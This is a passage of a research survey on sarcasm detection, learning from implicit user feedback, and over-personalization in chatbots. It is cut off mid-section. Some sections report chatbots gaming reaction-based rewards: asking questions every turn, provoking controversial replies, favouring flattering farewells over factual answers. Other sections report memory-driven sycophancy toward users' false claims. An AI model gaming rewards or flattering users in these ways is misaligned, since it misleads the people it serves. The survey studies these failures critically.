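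Some remarks can't be classified as sincere or sarcastic from the words alone. *ParaS2S* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation, includes requests that read as entirely positive but could be sarcastic in the right tone of voice, such as "Wow, you're really on top of things today!" The prompt that generates these requests forbids obvious signs of sarcasm such as capitals and scare quotes. If a voice assistant converts speech to text before the language model reads it, the tone is lost, and only the context can show what the user meant.

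### Types of sarcasm and familiar speakers

The type of sarcasm can help identify its target. Sarc7's seven types include self-deprecating sarcasm, for which Gao and colleagues give the example "Oh yeah, I'm a genius — I only failed twice!" A user who says this while debugging code is mocking themselves, so the chatbot has no reason to change how it writes.

Gao and colleagues took 690 lines of dialogue from television shows and had four people label each line as one of the seven types or as not sarcastic. A fifth person labelled the lines independently. The table shows the percentage of lines on which this person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed with the group's label. Claude either reasoned step by step or followed an "emotion prompt", an instruction to compare the emotion of the line with that of its context.

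| Type | Claude, step by step | Claude, emotion prompt | Fifth person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deprecating | 26 | 35 | 87 |
| Polite (insincere compliments) | 10 | 33 | 57 |
| Deadpan | 33 | 50 | 55 |
| Brooding (frustration behind politeness) | 6 | 9 | 39 |
| Not sarcastic | 91 | 66 | 95 |

With the step-by-step prompt, Claude classified 57.1% of the lines correctly, the highest accuracy of the five models tested. That is poor, because about half the lines aren't sarcastic and a model could score around 50% by always answering "not sarcastic". The best macro-F1 was 0.37, from Gemini 2.5 with the emotion prompt, compared with 0.67 for the fifth person.

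The low scores on brooding sarcasm partly reflect vague categories, since the fifth person agreed with the group on only 39% of those lines. "Lovely, a fourth disclaimer" could be brooding or deadpan, and the difference would hardly matter. By contrast, people found self-deprecating sarcasm easy to identify, but Claude usually got it wrong. Confusing it with a complaint would mean misjudging the remark's target.

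The emotion prompt improved Claude's results on four of these five types. On the last, Claude misclassified a third of the sincere lines. A chatbot that mistook sincere thanks for sarcasm that often would repeatedly stop doing things its users liked, so detecting more sarcasm isn't enough if the model also misreads more sincere statements.

Every model also misclassified a playful insult as obnoxious sarcasm. In the scene, a character named Raj catches his friend Howard in a lie and calls him a "big liar", which he means literally. A chatbot could make the same mistake when a user teases it about a real error, and if it then reversed the literal meaning, it would take a fair criticism as a compliment.

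Sarcasm may be easier to detect when the speaker is familiar. In *MuVaC*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a system to detect sarcasm in the same television dialogues from the text, video and sound. Its F1 was 88.0% when the speakers also appeared in the training data, but 74.7% when it was trained on other shows and tested on *Friends*. The situations and style of humour were also new in that test, so unfamiliar speakers may not account for the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot would understand a regular user's sarcasm better than a stranger's if its memory contains anything about how that user jokes.

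MuVaC generates an explanation of each line, including who is mocking whom, before it classifies the line as sarcastic or not. Replacing its explanations with the reference ones raised F1 from 88.0% to 98.6%, but a reference explanation largely reveals whether the line is sarcastic, so this gain is not strong evidence that explaining sarcasm is the key to detecting it. Removing the explanations lowered F1 only to 85.3%. Removing the features for facial expression and posture, which are unavailable in a text chat, lowered it further, to 82.7%.

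### Reasoning with a theory of conversation

Models can often interpret irony better when a prompt tells them how conversation works. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tested this in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* with 520 multiple-choice questions about short scenes, 125 of them on irony. In one scene, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The model has to choose what he meant, and the correct option is that he doesn't want to listen to the children's arguments.

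The study compared four main prompts. The first allowed only an answer, and the second asked for step-by-step reasoning. The third summarised Grice's theory, in which listeners assume a speaker is cooperating by being truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. If the literal meaning breaks one of these rules, listeners look for one that doesn't. The fourth summarised relevance theory, in which listeners look for an interpretation that is worth the effort of working it out.

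The father's remark shows why Grice's theory suits irony. He obviously doesn't believe what he is saying, but a listener who assumes he is still trying to communicate something has reason to treat the mismatch between his words and his beliefs as intended. The table shows the proportion of irony questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice's theory | Relevance theory |
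|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from reasoning at all. The theories added six points, or seven or eight questions, which brought it to about the human level. The theories helped phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B more, which got worse when they reasoned without guidance. Perhaps unguided reasoning led them to a literal reading, though Sato and colleagues say they haven't established why the method works.

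The researchers also tested whether any impressive-sounding theory would work as well in the prompt. They tried an invented theory, in which a remark's meaning depends mainly on the physical distance between the speakers, and real but irrelevant theories such as graph theory. None of these did as well on the whole set of questions as full summaries of Grice's theory or relevance theory. However, when the prompt gave only a theory's name, GPT-4o scored 0.900 with the invented theory and 0.902 with Grice's. Most of the benefit beyond that of naming a theory seems to come from the description of how listeners reason, which a developer could easily add to a memory system's instructions.

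GPT-4o got some questions wrong no matter which prompt it was given. In one, a teacher says of a new pupil who did badly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The correct answer is that he thinks she isn't very clever, but he could also mean it sincerely and disagree with the exam result. Sato and colleagues suggest that even people might need more context to answer.

### Replying to what the user meant

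A chatbot usually has to reply to a sarcastic remark, not choose its meaning from a list. Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, tested whether a model's reply fits the intended meaning or the literal one. For each remark, GPT-4 wrote two reference conversations in which the speaker is direct. Applied to the disclaimers, they might be:

| | What the user says directly | Reference reply |
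|---|---|---|
| Intended meaning | "I'm tired of all these disclaimers." | "Sorry, I'll leave them out." |
| Literal meaning | "I'm pleased to have a fourth disclaimer." | "Glad you found it useful!" |

The model being tested sees only the original remark and its context. Its reply passes if:

similarity(reply, reference for intended meaning) > similarity(reply, reference for literal meaning)

GPT-4 judges which reference is closer. It agreed with individual human judges 77% of the time on average, while the human judges agreed with one another 80% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore almost as reliable as another person, but the measure is noisy.

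Yerukola and colleagues tested five open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr families on irony, metaphor, indirect requests and remarks that break Grice's rules, such as a sudden change of subject. On average, 50 to 55% of the replies passed, compared with 50% for random choice. The models did better on average when they only had to pick the intended meaning from a list. A list shows the model what kind of answer is correct and lets it compare the options, so multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a model will handle a conversation.

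Even when the prompt stated both the intended meaning and the type of non-literal language, Mistral's best result was 75%. It reached 60% when it had to work out the meaning before replying. Similarly, in the flight experiments, Gemma made poor use of preferences stated in words.

The similarity criterion is a weak test of preference inference. "Sorry, I'll keep my answers short" would pass because it is closer to the apology than to the cheerful reply, yet the user may have wanted a long answer with specific warnings. The criterion can also fail a good reply. "You're welcome, the fifth is on its way" shows that the chatbot understood the joke, but its wording resembles the literal, cheerful reply.

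These results come from models that are now several generations old. Both studies drew their irony scenes from the same earlier research, so GPT-4o's score of 0.92 suggests that interpretation has improved a good deal since then. But Sato and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers, and they list dialogue among the tasks on which they haven't verified their method. No follow-up seems to measure how newer models reply to irony, so it is unclear how much of the gap between interpreting and replying remains.

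### How people compare

People miss sarcasm in writing too, although it is hard to say how often. Strangers who labelled the tweets in Oprea and Magdy's dataset had an F-score of 0.616, but that figure combines sarcasm they missed with sincere tweets they took for sarcasm, so it isn't a miss rate.

Whether a statement counts as sarcastic also depends on who labels it. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan, 2018) uses labels from both writers and readers. In its Twitter and Reddit data, writers marked their own posts as sarcastic, for instance with "#sarcasm" or "/s". Readers labeled the IAC-V2 forum posts, so we don't know whether the writers meant to be sarcastic.

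Both kinds of label can be wrong. Readers' labels leave out any sarcasm the readers missed and can include sincere posts. Authors' labels are closer to what preference inference needs, but an author who adds "/s" probably expects some people to miss the joke, and one who thinks it is obvious may leave the tag off, so the post is counted as sincere. Because IAC-V2 uses readers' labels, WM-SAR's 79.1% on it measures agreement with readers. A model that correctly understood an author would be marked wrong wherever the readers had misjudged the post.

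Both people and models have trouble recognizing sarcasm without context. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, a Twitter user writes of having one more reason to feel "really great about flying". The tweet could seem sincere on its own, but it replies to one explaining that window shades stay open during take-off and landing so people can see if there is a fire. Their neural networks detected sarcasm better when the input included the previous message. Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a simple classifier often failed on the Reddit comments for which human annotators had asked to see more context.

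Direct comparisons between models and people give mixed results. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 roughly matched people at judging sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance but had trouble with sarcasm. GPT-4o later roughly matched people on irony questions, with help from the prompts. On seven types of sarcasm, the models tested did far worse than a fifth annotator.

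Several models from 2025 are very good at either recognising that a remark is sarcastic or choosing its meaning from a list, so the blanket claim that language models can't understand sarcasm is wrong if understanding means either of these. The claim is closer to the truth for some small models, for subtle distinctions between types, and for remarks whose context is missing, though people struggle with such remarks too. None of the studies covers the flagship models of mid-2026, which may do better.

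### From sarcasm to a preference

Detecting sarcasm, even perfectly, is only a small part of inferring what a user wants. Suppose one user types "Lovely, a fourth disclaimer" because they want no disclaimers, and another types it because one would have been enough. A detector that labels both remarks sarcastic is right both times, but the identical labels give the chatbot no basis for treating the two users differently.

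Detecting sarcasm may do little on its own to identify what a user wants. Suppose a model recognises 99% of such remarks and always concludes that the user wants no disclaimers. If 30% of the users who make these remarks want that, the model identifies the right preference in 0.99 × 0.30 = 29.7% of cases. Perfect detection would raise this to 30%. If the model instead used the word "fourth" and the earlier conversation to infer the right preference for 60% of the remarks it recognised, it would reach 59.4% with the same detection rate.

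No published benchmark appears to measure whether models can infer a preference from a sarcastic remark. Such a test would have to fix the user's preference before anyone wrote the remark. Two existing tests come close. RealPref starts from a known preference, but its stylistic hints needn't be sarcastic. *SocialNLI* (2025) starts from dialogue and has a language model rate how likely it is that a question about the dialogue requires understanding sarcasm or irony, but the answer needn't be a preference.

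The scene in the car comes closest to testing whether a model can infer a preference, because the correct answer, "he doesn't want to listen to his kids' arguments", is one. But the model only has to pick it from four options, and two of the others are that the father enjoys the fighting and that he is remembering his wife's birthday. A chatbot would have to work out, without any options, whether he wants silence, a truce or a different topic, and for how long.

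## User reactions as feedback for training

A user can correct a chatbot that misreads a joke, but if a developer trains the model on that misreading, the mistake can also affect other users. Developers still want to learn from what users say, because few people rate answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users give explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up.

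A reaction becomes a training signal in four steps:

1. The model gives an answer.
2. The user writes the next message.
3. The feedback decoder labels the answer positive, neutral or negative.
4. Training makes positively labelled answers more likely. Some methods also make negatively labelled answers less likely.

### Learning from players' replies

The picture game in Chen and colleagues' 2024 study is a good example because each round has a right answer. A player sees ten abstract shapes and describes the three to five targets among them to a model, which can select or deselect shapes. The player's next message usually shows how well the model did, as in "no that is a bird, try again".

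For each action, the system keeps a record and then adds a label:

(x, a, p, f) → label = φ(x, a, f)

Here x is the context before the action, a is the action, p is the probability the model gave that action, f is the rest of the conversation, and φ is the feedback decoder. The decoder was the original version of IDEFICS2-8B, the model that played the game, and had no access to the targets.

The decoder's prompt associates negative feedback with corrections and words like "no", and positive feedback with "good", "yes" or the user moving on. It also includes the instruction "Lean towards negative if it sounds neutral." This makes most sense in the version of the decoder with only two labels, where a neutral reply has to count as positive or negative.

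The decoder's tendency toward negative labels also suits filtered fine-tuning, the training method that worked best, in which the model learns to imitate actions labeled positive and ignores the rest. Mislabeling a good action as negative removes one training example, while mislabeling a bad action as positive teaches the model to repeat it.

Over six rounds of play and retraining, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%. Chen and colleagues brought back the original model during the last round, and it succeeded in only 33% of games, so the improvement didn't come from players getting better at describing shapes. Methods that also used negative labels did worse, perhaps because learning that one action is wrong doesn't identify which of the many others is right.

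Human annotators judged that more than 90% of the actions the decoder labelled positive had received a positive or neutral reaction. But the game encouraged blunt replies and gave players little reason to be ironic, because they had 25 seconds to type each message and earned a bonus for success. In 93% of cases, three annotators agreed on whether the player was satisfied, whereas the annotators who judged satisfaction in WildChat agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

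### What misread sarcasm does to the labels

Suppose the true label y is +1 if the user liked the answer and −1 if they didn't, and the decoder flips it with probability e. The expected label is then:

E[decoded label] = (1 − e) × y + e × (−y) = (1 − 2e) × y

If the error rate e is 0.1 for every kind of message, the measured difference in how much users like two styles of answer shrinks to 80% of its true size but keeps the right sign. A developer can compensate for this by collecting more data, and would need about 1 ÷ 0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many labels to detect a small difference. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the measured difference has the wrong sign.

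Sarcasm doesn't spread its errors evenly, because it mostly affects messages that sound like praise. Take 1,000 replies, of which 60 sound like praise and 12 of those are sarcastic. If the decoder takes the sarcasm literally and gets everything else right:

- 12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2% of all its labels are wrong.
- 12 ÷ 60 = 20% of its praise labels are wrong.

If only praise counts as positive, filtered fine-tuning uses just the 60 replies that the decoder labels as praise. Even though the decoder is 98.8% accurate overall, one in five of the answers the model is then trained to imitate annoyed the user.

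The errors could also cluster around one feature of the answers. Suppose 15 of the 60 replies follow answers with repeated disclaimers, and ten of those 15 are sarcastic, like "Lovely, a fourth disclaimer". If all 15 are decoded as praise, their labels average +1, but the true average is (5 − 10) ÷ 15 = −0.33. Training on the decoded labels would encourage disclaimers, although most of these users disliked them. Only two of the other 45 labels are wrong, so the model could improve in most respects while its use of disclaimers gets worse.

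Plain complaints may not correct the mistake. Suppose 30 other users write "too many warnings". If complaints and praise are weighted equally, the complaints total −30, against +15 from the apparent praise. Filtered fine-tuning discards all 30 complaints. Chen and colleagues used rewards of 1 and −0.1 in another method, and with those values the complaints total only −3 before any further weighting.

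Models differ in how often they mistake criticism for approval. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from reactions as it works, with help from a "teacher". The teacher wrote 6,506 reactions of various kinds, then classified each as yes, no or not clear. It labeled about half of its own polite complaints and sarcastic remarks as yes.

If the teacher had labeled the other half "no", the labels would cancel out. If it labeled them "not clear" and the system ignored them, the result would be worse, because only the mistaken labels would remain.

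The newest version of the system learns from a reaction only if it first classifies it as a clear verdict, such as "I said size 9." This filter should help with vague replies, but it can't exclude a sarcastic remark that the model confidently mistakes for acceptance. A model wrote the reactions, so the error rate with real users could be higher or lower.

### Feedback in ordinary conversations

Conversations with chatbots contain a lot of feedback if the definition is broad. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. They counted praise as positive feedback and divided negative feedback into four types:

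- rephrasing the request
- saying that the answer is wrong
- saying that it is wrong and how to fix it
- asking for something the answer left out

One study checked every user message after the first in 109 conversations for feedback. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback in later messages was negative, and praise was rare. The sample is small, and the definition of feedback includes requests such as one for a y-axis label on a chart. A user who asks for that may be annoyed by the omission, or may have only just thought of it.

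Praise can be a bad training signal even when the decoder correctly labels it as positive. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests, and some in LMSYS used praise to encourage it to help with harmful tasks.

Finding feedback automatically was difficult too. When GPT-4o mini checked every message, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. It did better on short excerpts that always ended with feedback. GPT-4o mini is now an old model, so these figures are better evidence about the data behind earlier studies than about how well a model could detect feedback today.

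### Using what the user said

A positive or negative label doesn't record why the user reacted that way. Liu and colleagues tested whether keeping the reason helps. They gave GPT-4o mini the user's request, the original answer and the user's complaint, and had it write a better answer. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answer to the original request.

For comparison, GPT-4o mini also answered the same requests without seeing the complaint, as well as a random selection of requests. Another method, KTO, used only the positive and negative labels. The table shows the results for training on WildChat.

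| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Labels only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, but lowered scores on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. With LMSYS as the training data, showing the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score, made no difference to Mistral's, and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench.

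Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that targeted corrections may help only with easier tasks. The other is that WildBench requests already specify what the user wants, and a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

The training setup makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose a user asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the y-axis. The training example pairs the first request with the labeled chart and leaves out the follow-up, so the model learns this user's preference as if it were part of the original request. Adding a label is usually harmless. But if a user's follow-up was "shorter", the same method teaches the model to give a shorter answer to the original request, even though the next person who makes that request may want the details.

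A comparison of the answers themselves supports the same conclusion. It used a reward model, which predicts how good people will think an answer is, to score the LMSYS answers written with and without the complaint. Those written with the complaint scored higher in 48% of cases when the model was given the complaint, but in only 19% when it was given just the original request.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the content of a reaction without writing a new answer or assigning a label. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in its original answer:

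A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) ÷ π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here x is the conversation before the answer, o is the user's next message, y_i is a token in the answer, y_<i is the part of the answer before that token, and π is the probability the model assigns. Training makes the token more likely if A_i is positive, which means the token looks better in hindsight, and less likely if A_i is negative.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for only YES or NO. The model says yes and adds that water is wet, and the user repeats the instruction. Ideally, training on this reaction would make the extra words less likely without making "YES" less likely, but a single negative label for the whole response would penalise both.

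In one study, four models were trained on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an LLM judge to compare answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard maths and coding problems. Neither of the two Olmo 3 models improved by as much as two points on any test.

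The gains on IFEval suggest that learning from follow-up messages doesn't have to make a model worse at following instructions. They don't settle what went wrong on WildBench, because the models, tests and training methods were all different.

This method has no separate feedback decoder, but the model still has to interpret the reaction correctly. If it interprets "Lovely, a fourth disclaimer" as a complaint, the disclaimer should become less probable in hindsight. If it interprets the remark as praise, the sign of A_i could flip for the disclaimer's words. Assigning credit to individual words makes a correct interpretation more useful, but it also concentrates the effect of a misreading on the words the user complained about.

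*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trains a model on users' comments in real conversations and on each user's longer history. It reports clear improvements when results are measured for individual users. However, it used a fixed set of conversations, so the results don't show what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions to its own changing answers, as the model in the picture game did.

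### Dissatisfaction without a complaint

An unhappy user may ask the next question without complaining. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such dissatisfaction can be detected from the text, using ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The English data has 824 user messages from 107 conversations. The task was to identify the 17.8% of messages that followed a marked answer.

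The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A detector ranks messages by how dissatisfied the user seems, and a developer decides how far down the list to flag. Precision is the share of flagged messages that follow a dissatisfying answer, and recall is the share of all messages following a dissatisfying answer that are flagged. Flagging more messages raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall.

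A perfect ranking scores 100%. A random ranking has an expected score of 17.8%, because about 17.8% of the flagged messages are correct wherever the developer stops. The table shows the AUPRC of some detectors by the text they received.

| Detector | User's message | Message and chatbot's answer | Message and user's previous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
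| GPT-5.1, two examples | 26.1 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| BERT-small, trained on the task | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Anomaly detection with OpenAI embeddings | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

GPT-5.1 beat chance by only about eight points when given just the user's message. Adding the chatbot's answer removed most of that advantage, which is surprising given how much context helps with sarcasm. In one error, a user followed an answer about programming with a line of code, and GPT-5.1 apparently treated the change of topic as dissatisfaction.

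Anomaly detection turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and measures how isolated it is from similar texts. A message like "SHORTER" contains little information on its own, but it stands out after a full request for an Instagram bio. Adding the user's previous message raised the score from 20.0% to 32.8%. Many of the messages expressing dissatisfaction that became easier to detect were short or noticeably different in style from the previous message.

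The method can miss dissatisfaction when users repeat themselves. One person asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, then "5 more", and was dissatisfied with the answer in between. The two messages are almost the same, so the method doesn't flag the second as an anomaly.

It is too early to conclude that comparing messages is the best approach. BERT-small, a much older and simpler model, scored about as well using only the current message. Messages from the same conversation could also appear in both the training and test data. The gain from adding the previous message was also not clear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, although those collections had only 6 to 26 conversations each.

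All the scores are low partly because the label describes how the user felt about the answer, even if the next message doesn't show it. Some messages may contain no evidence of dissatisfaction, which is a problem for a decoder that counts moving on as approval. In the picture game, moving on usually meant that the model had chosen the right shape, but in ordinary chat it could mean that the user has given up.

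### Mouse movements and gaze

How users behave while reading might reveal reactions they don't put into words. Chang and colleagues had 59 crowdworkers ask chatbots about unfamiliar topics and recorded their mouse movements and, through a webcam, roughly where they were looking. In 695 cases, the workers saw two answers side by side and chose the one they preferred.

Models that predicted the choice from the text alone were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far they read was right 64% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data.

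The 64% accuracy is probably slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the cases they later tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%, still better than with the text alone.

The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results out of 10. The average improvement was 0.12 points with predictions from text, 0.35 with mouse features but no gaze, and 0.19 with both mouse and gaze features. Gaze data improved the predictions but reduced the gain from training, possibly because webcam data is noisy.

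A small check with human judges, covering 30 prompts and one of the eight models, raises doubts about the scores. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers 0.47 points better after training on the text-based predictions, while the human judges rated them 0.41 points worse. Both rated the version with mouse and gaze features as an improvement.

Mouse movements don't convey sarcasm, but they can still be ambiguous. People tended to spend longer on answers they liked, but someone might also linger over a confusing paragraph. The data also doesn't show what people liked about an answer. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without consent.

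### When a proxy becomes the goal

A model trained to get a certain reaction from users may find ways to do so without giving better answers. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) rewarded chatbots when users wrote positive messages, continued the conversation, typed more words or laughed. They measured laughter by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the chatbots for asking questions.

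Some models learned to ask a question every turn and use the maximum number of tokens, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?" To prevent this, Jaques and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

objective = E[r] ÷ c − D_KL(q ‖ p)

Here r is the reward, and D_KL measures how much the trained model's distribution of answers, q, differs from the original model's, p. A larger c gives the reward less weight. With the penalty, the models wrote more natural sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

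Among models trained on a single reward, people rated the one trained on positive sentiment highest, at 15.4 out of 35. The model trained on conversation length scored 13.6, and the one trained on users' own votes, which were too rare to be of much use, scored 13.0. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. Training on the full set of rewards drew more of the desired reactions but didn't improve quality ratings over the original model.

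Training a chatbot to get certain user reactions can directly reward bad behaviour. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, each system generated 20 possible messages and sent the one most likely to get a particular response from the user. The table compares some of these systems with Meta's original BlenderBot chatbot. The first column is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the new message minus the percentage in which they preferred the original.

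| What the system aimed for | Net preference | Controversial (%) | Unfriendly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | n/a | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| A positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

The system that aimed for any reply sent more controversial and unfriendly messages, perhaps because provoking people keeps them talking. A long reply can also be an angry one. Yet people liked the messages from the 20-word system best overall, so a developer who looks only at the average preference score can miss an unwanted change.

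Aiming for positive or joyful replies made the chatbot friendlier, but it could also discourage it from discussing serious subjects.

A later study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), had similar trouble with a reaction that users chose themselves. Its reward model was trained to predict which messages from Meta AI would receive a "love" reaction, using a million conversations, 10% of which included that reaction. Users often gave it to encouraging messages and to ones that ended the conversation pleasantly.

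The reward model learned to give high scores to emotional, empathetic language and farewells. One message it scored highly includes the line "Keep shining your light!" and a goodbye. Although users also gave "love" reactions to factual answers that seemed correct, the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

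## Deciding whether to act on an inferred preference

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to polish a dull work email and adds, "Put a pun in before I lose consciousness." The chatbot correctly infers that the user likes playful writing and saves this to its memory. A month later, the user asks for a letter to their bank about a late loan payment. The chatbot opens the letter with "Plot twist! My March payment is stuck in traffic," although the user probably wants a serious tone when writing to the bank.

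The chatbot interpreted the joke correctly, and the user still likes puns. But the user needs the bank to take the letter seriously, so putting puns in it is over-personalization.

A preference can also be private. If a user likes afternoon meetings because they have medical treatment in the mornings, an email to colleagues should suggest the afternoon and leave out the reason. Some preferences are irrelevant. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a feature that lets Google's Gemini assistant draw on a user's email and photos. In one of its examples, an assistant builds a user's trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them.

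Better inference wouldn't prevent these mistakes, but it would help with an example in Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, where the model wrongly infers that a user loves golf from hundreds of photos of them at a golf course.

### How often models apply the wrong preferences

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on formal messages like the letter to the bank. They combined 10 fictional users with 39 pairs of recipient and task, such as a court clerk and a request for more time to file a document. Each user has five preferences, covering the role the model should play, its style and tone, markers such as emojis, and a nickname. Three of the researchers independently judged which preferences suited each message, and the benchmark includes only the cases where all three agreed.

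The prompt states the preferences in plain text, and every model could list them perfectly when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the errors. The table shows how often some of the models applied unsuitable and suitable preferences. For the last two columns, the prompt also told the model to leave out unsuitable preferences.

| Model | Unsuitable applied (%) | Suitable applied (%) | Unsuitable, with instruction (%) | Suitable, with instruction (%) |
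|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 88.7 | 12.8 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 | 87.6 | 40.7 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 87.9 | 14.0 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 87.3 | 21.5 | 86.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 49.8 | n/a | n/a |

Without the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between the two kinds of preference. One model told a tenant screening company that the user's rental history probably looked "as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". Mistral 7B applied the fewest unsuitable preferences, but only because it applied few preferences of any kind.

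The instruction helped a great deal and had little downside. Yoon and colleagues rightly point out that it doesn't solve the problem. Each message has 3.3 unsuitable preferences on average, so even Gemini's improved rate leaves about 0.4 per message. Reasoning didn't solve it either, because it raised the rates for both suitable and unsuitable preferences in the two model families they compared.

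BenchPreS covers only clear-cut, formal cases. RPEval, the benchmark from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, covers everyday requests. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. The model has to choose one of three labels:

- Ignore: the preference has no place in the answer.
- Support: the preference can enrich the answer, but general suggestions are also welcome.
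- Dominate: the answer has to follow the preference.

People correctly chose "Ignore" in 86% of the cases that called for it. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 38%, GPT-4.1 in 28%, GPT-5 in 12% and Qwen2.5-7B in 6%. The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. That may be true of the three larger models, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest, did worst.

When the models wrote full answers, they often restricted their suggestions to the user's known tastes or added unnecessary personalized suggestions. They rarely ignored a relevant preference.

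To reduce these errors, the researchers apply Bayes' rule to the user's request. Their method, RP-Reasoner, lists possible intentions and ranks them by how closely the request matches what someone with that intention would have typed, and separately by how plausible the intention is given the user's history. It then picks the intention with the best combined rank. For example, a user who wanted energetic music at bedtime would probably have said so, which counts against that intention.

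On failures from a commercial assistant, the method also raised the share of cases in which the model handled every preference correctly from 48% to 73%. A simple reminder to judge whether each preference was relevant lowered the share to 13%, so the kind of instruction that worked for formal letters can make results worse elsewhere.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions to test whether giving a chatbot a memory leads to irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers, and sycophancy (deferring to the user at the expense of accuracy or objectivity). Adding a memory system lowered scores by 26 to 61%. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a model without a memory has no personal details to bring up. The sycophancy results are more informative. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting users' false factual claims fell from 81 out of 100 without a memory to 39 when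 it could search past conversations.

Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved old messages even when they were irrelevant to the question. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the memories helped somewhat, but often made the models worse at using relevant preferences.

Over-personalization can also make an answer too narrow. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this by the share of useful suggestions that remain in a personalized answer. The coffee-shop trip would score poorly on this measure even if every café were excellent.

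### Knowing, deciding and generating

These benchmarks mostly score what the model finally produces. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* looks for the point where the process goes wrong. Take the pun in the bank letter. It could have got there through a failure at any of three stages:

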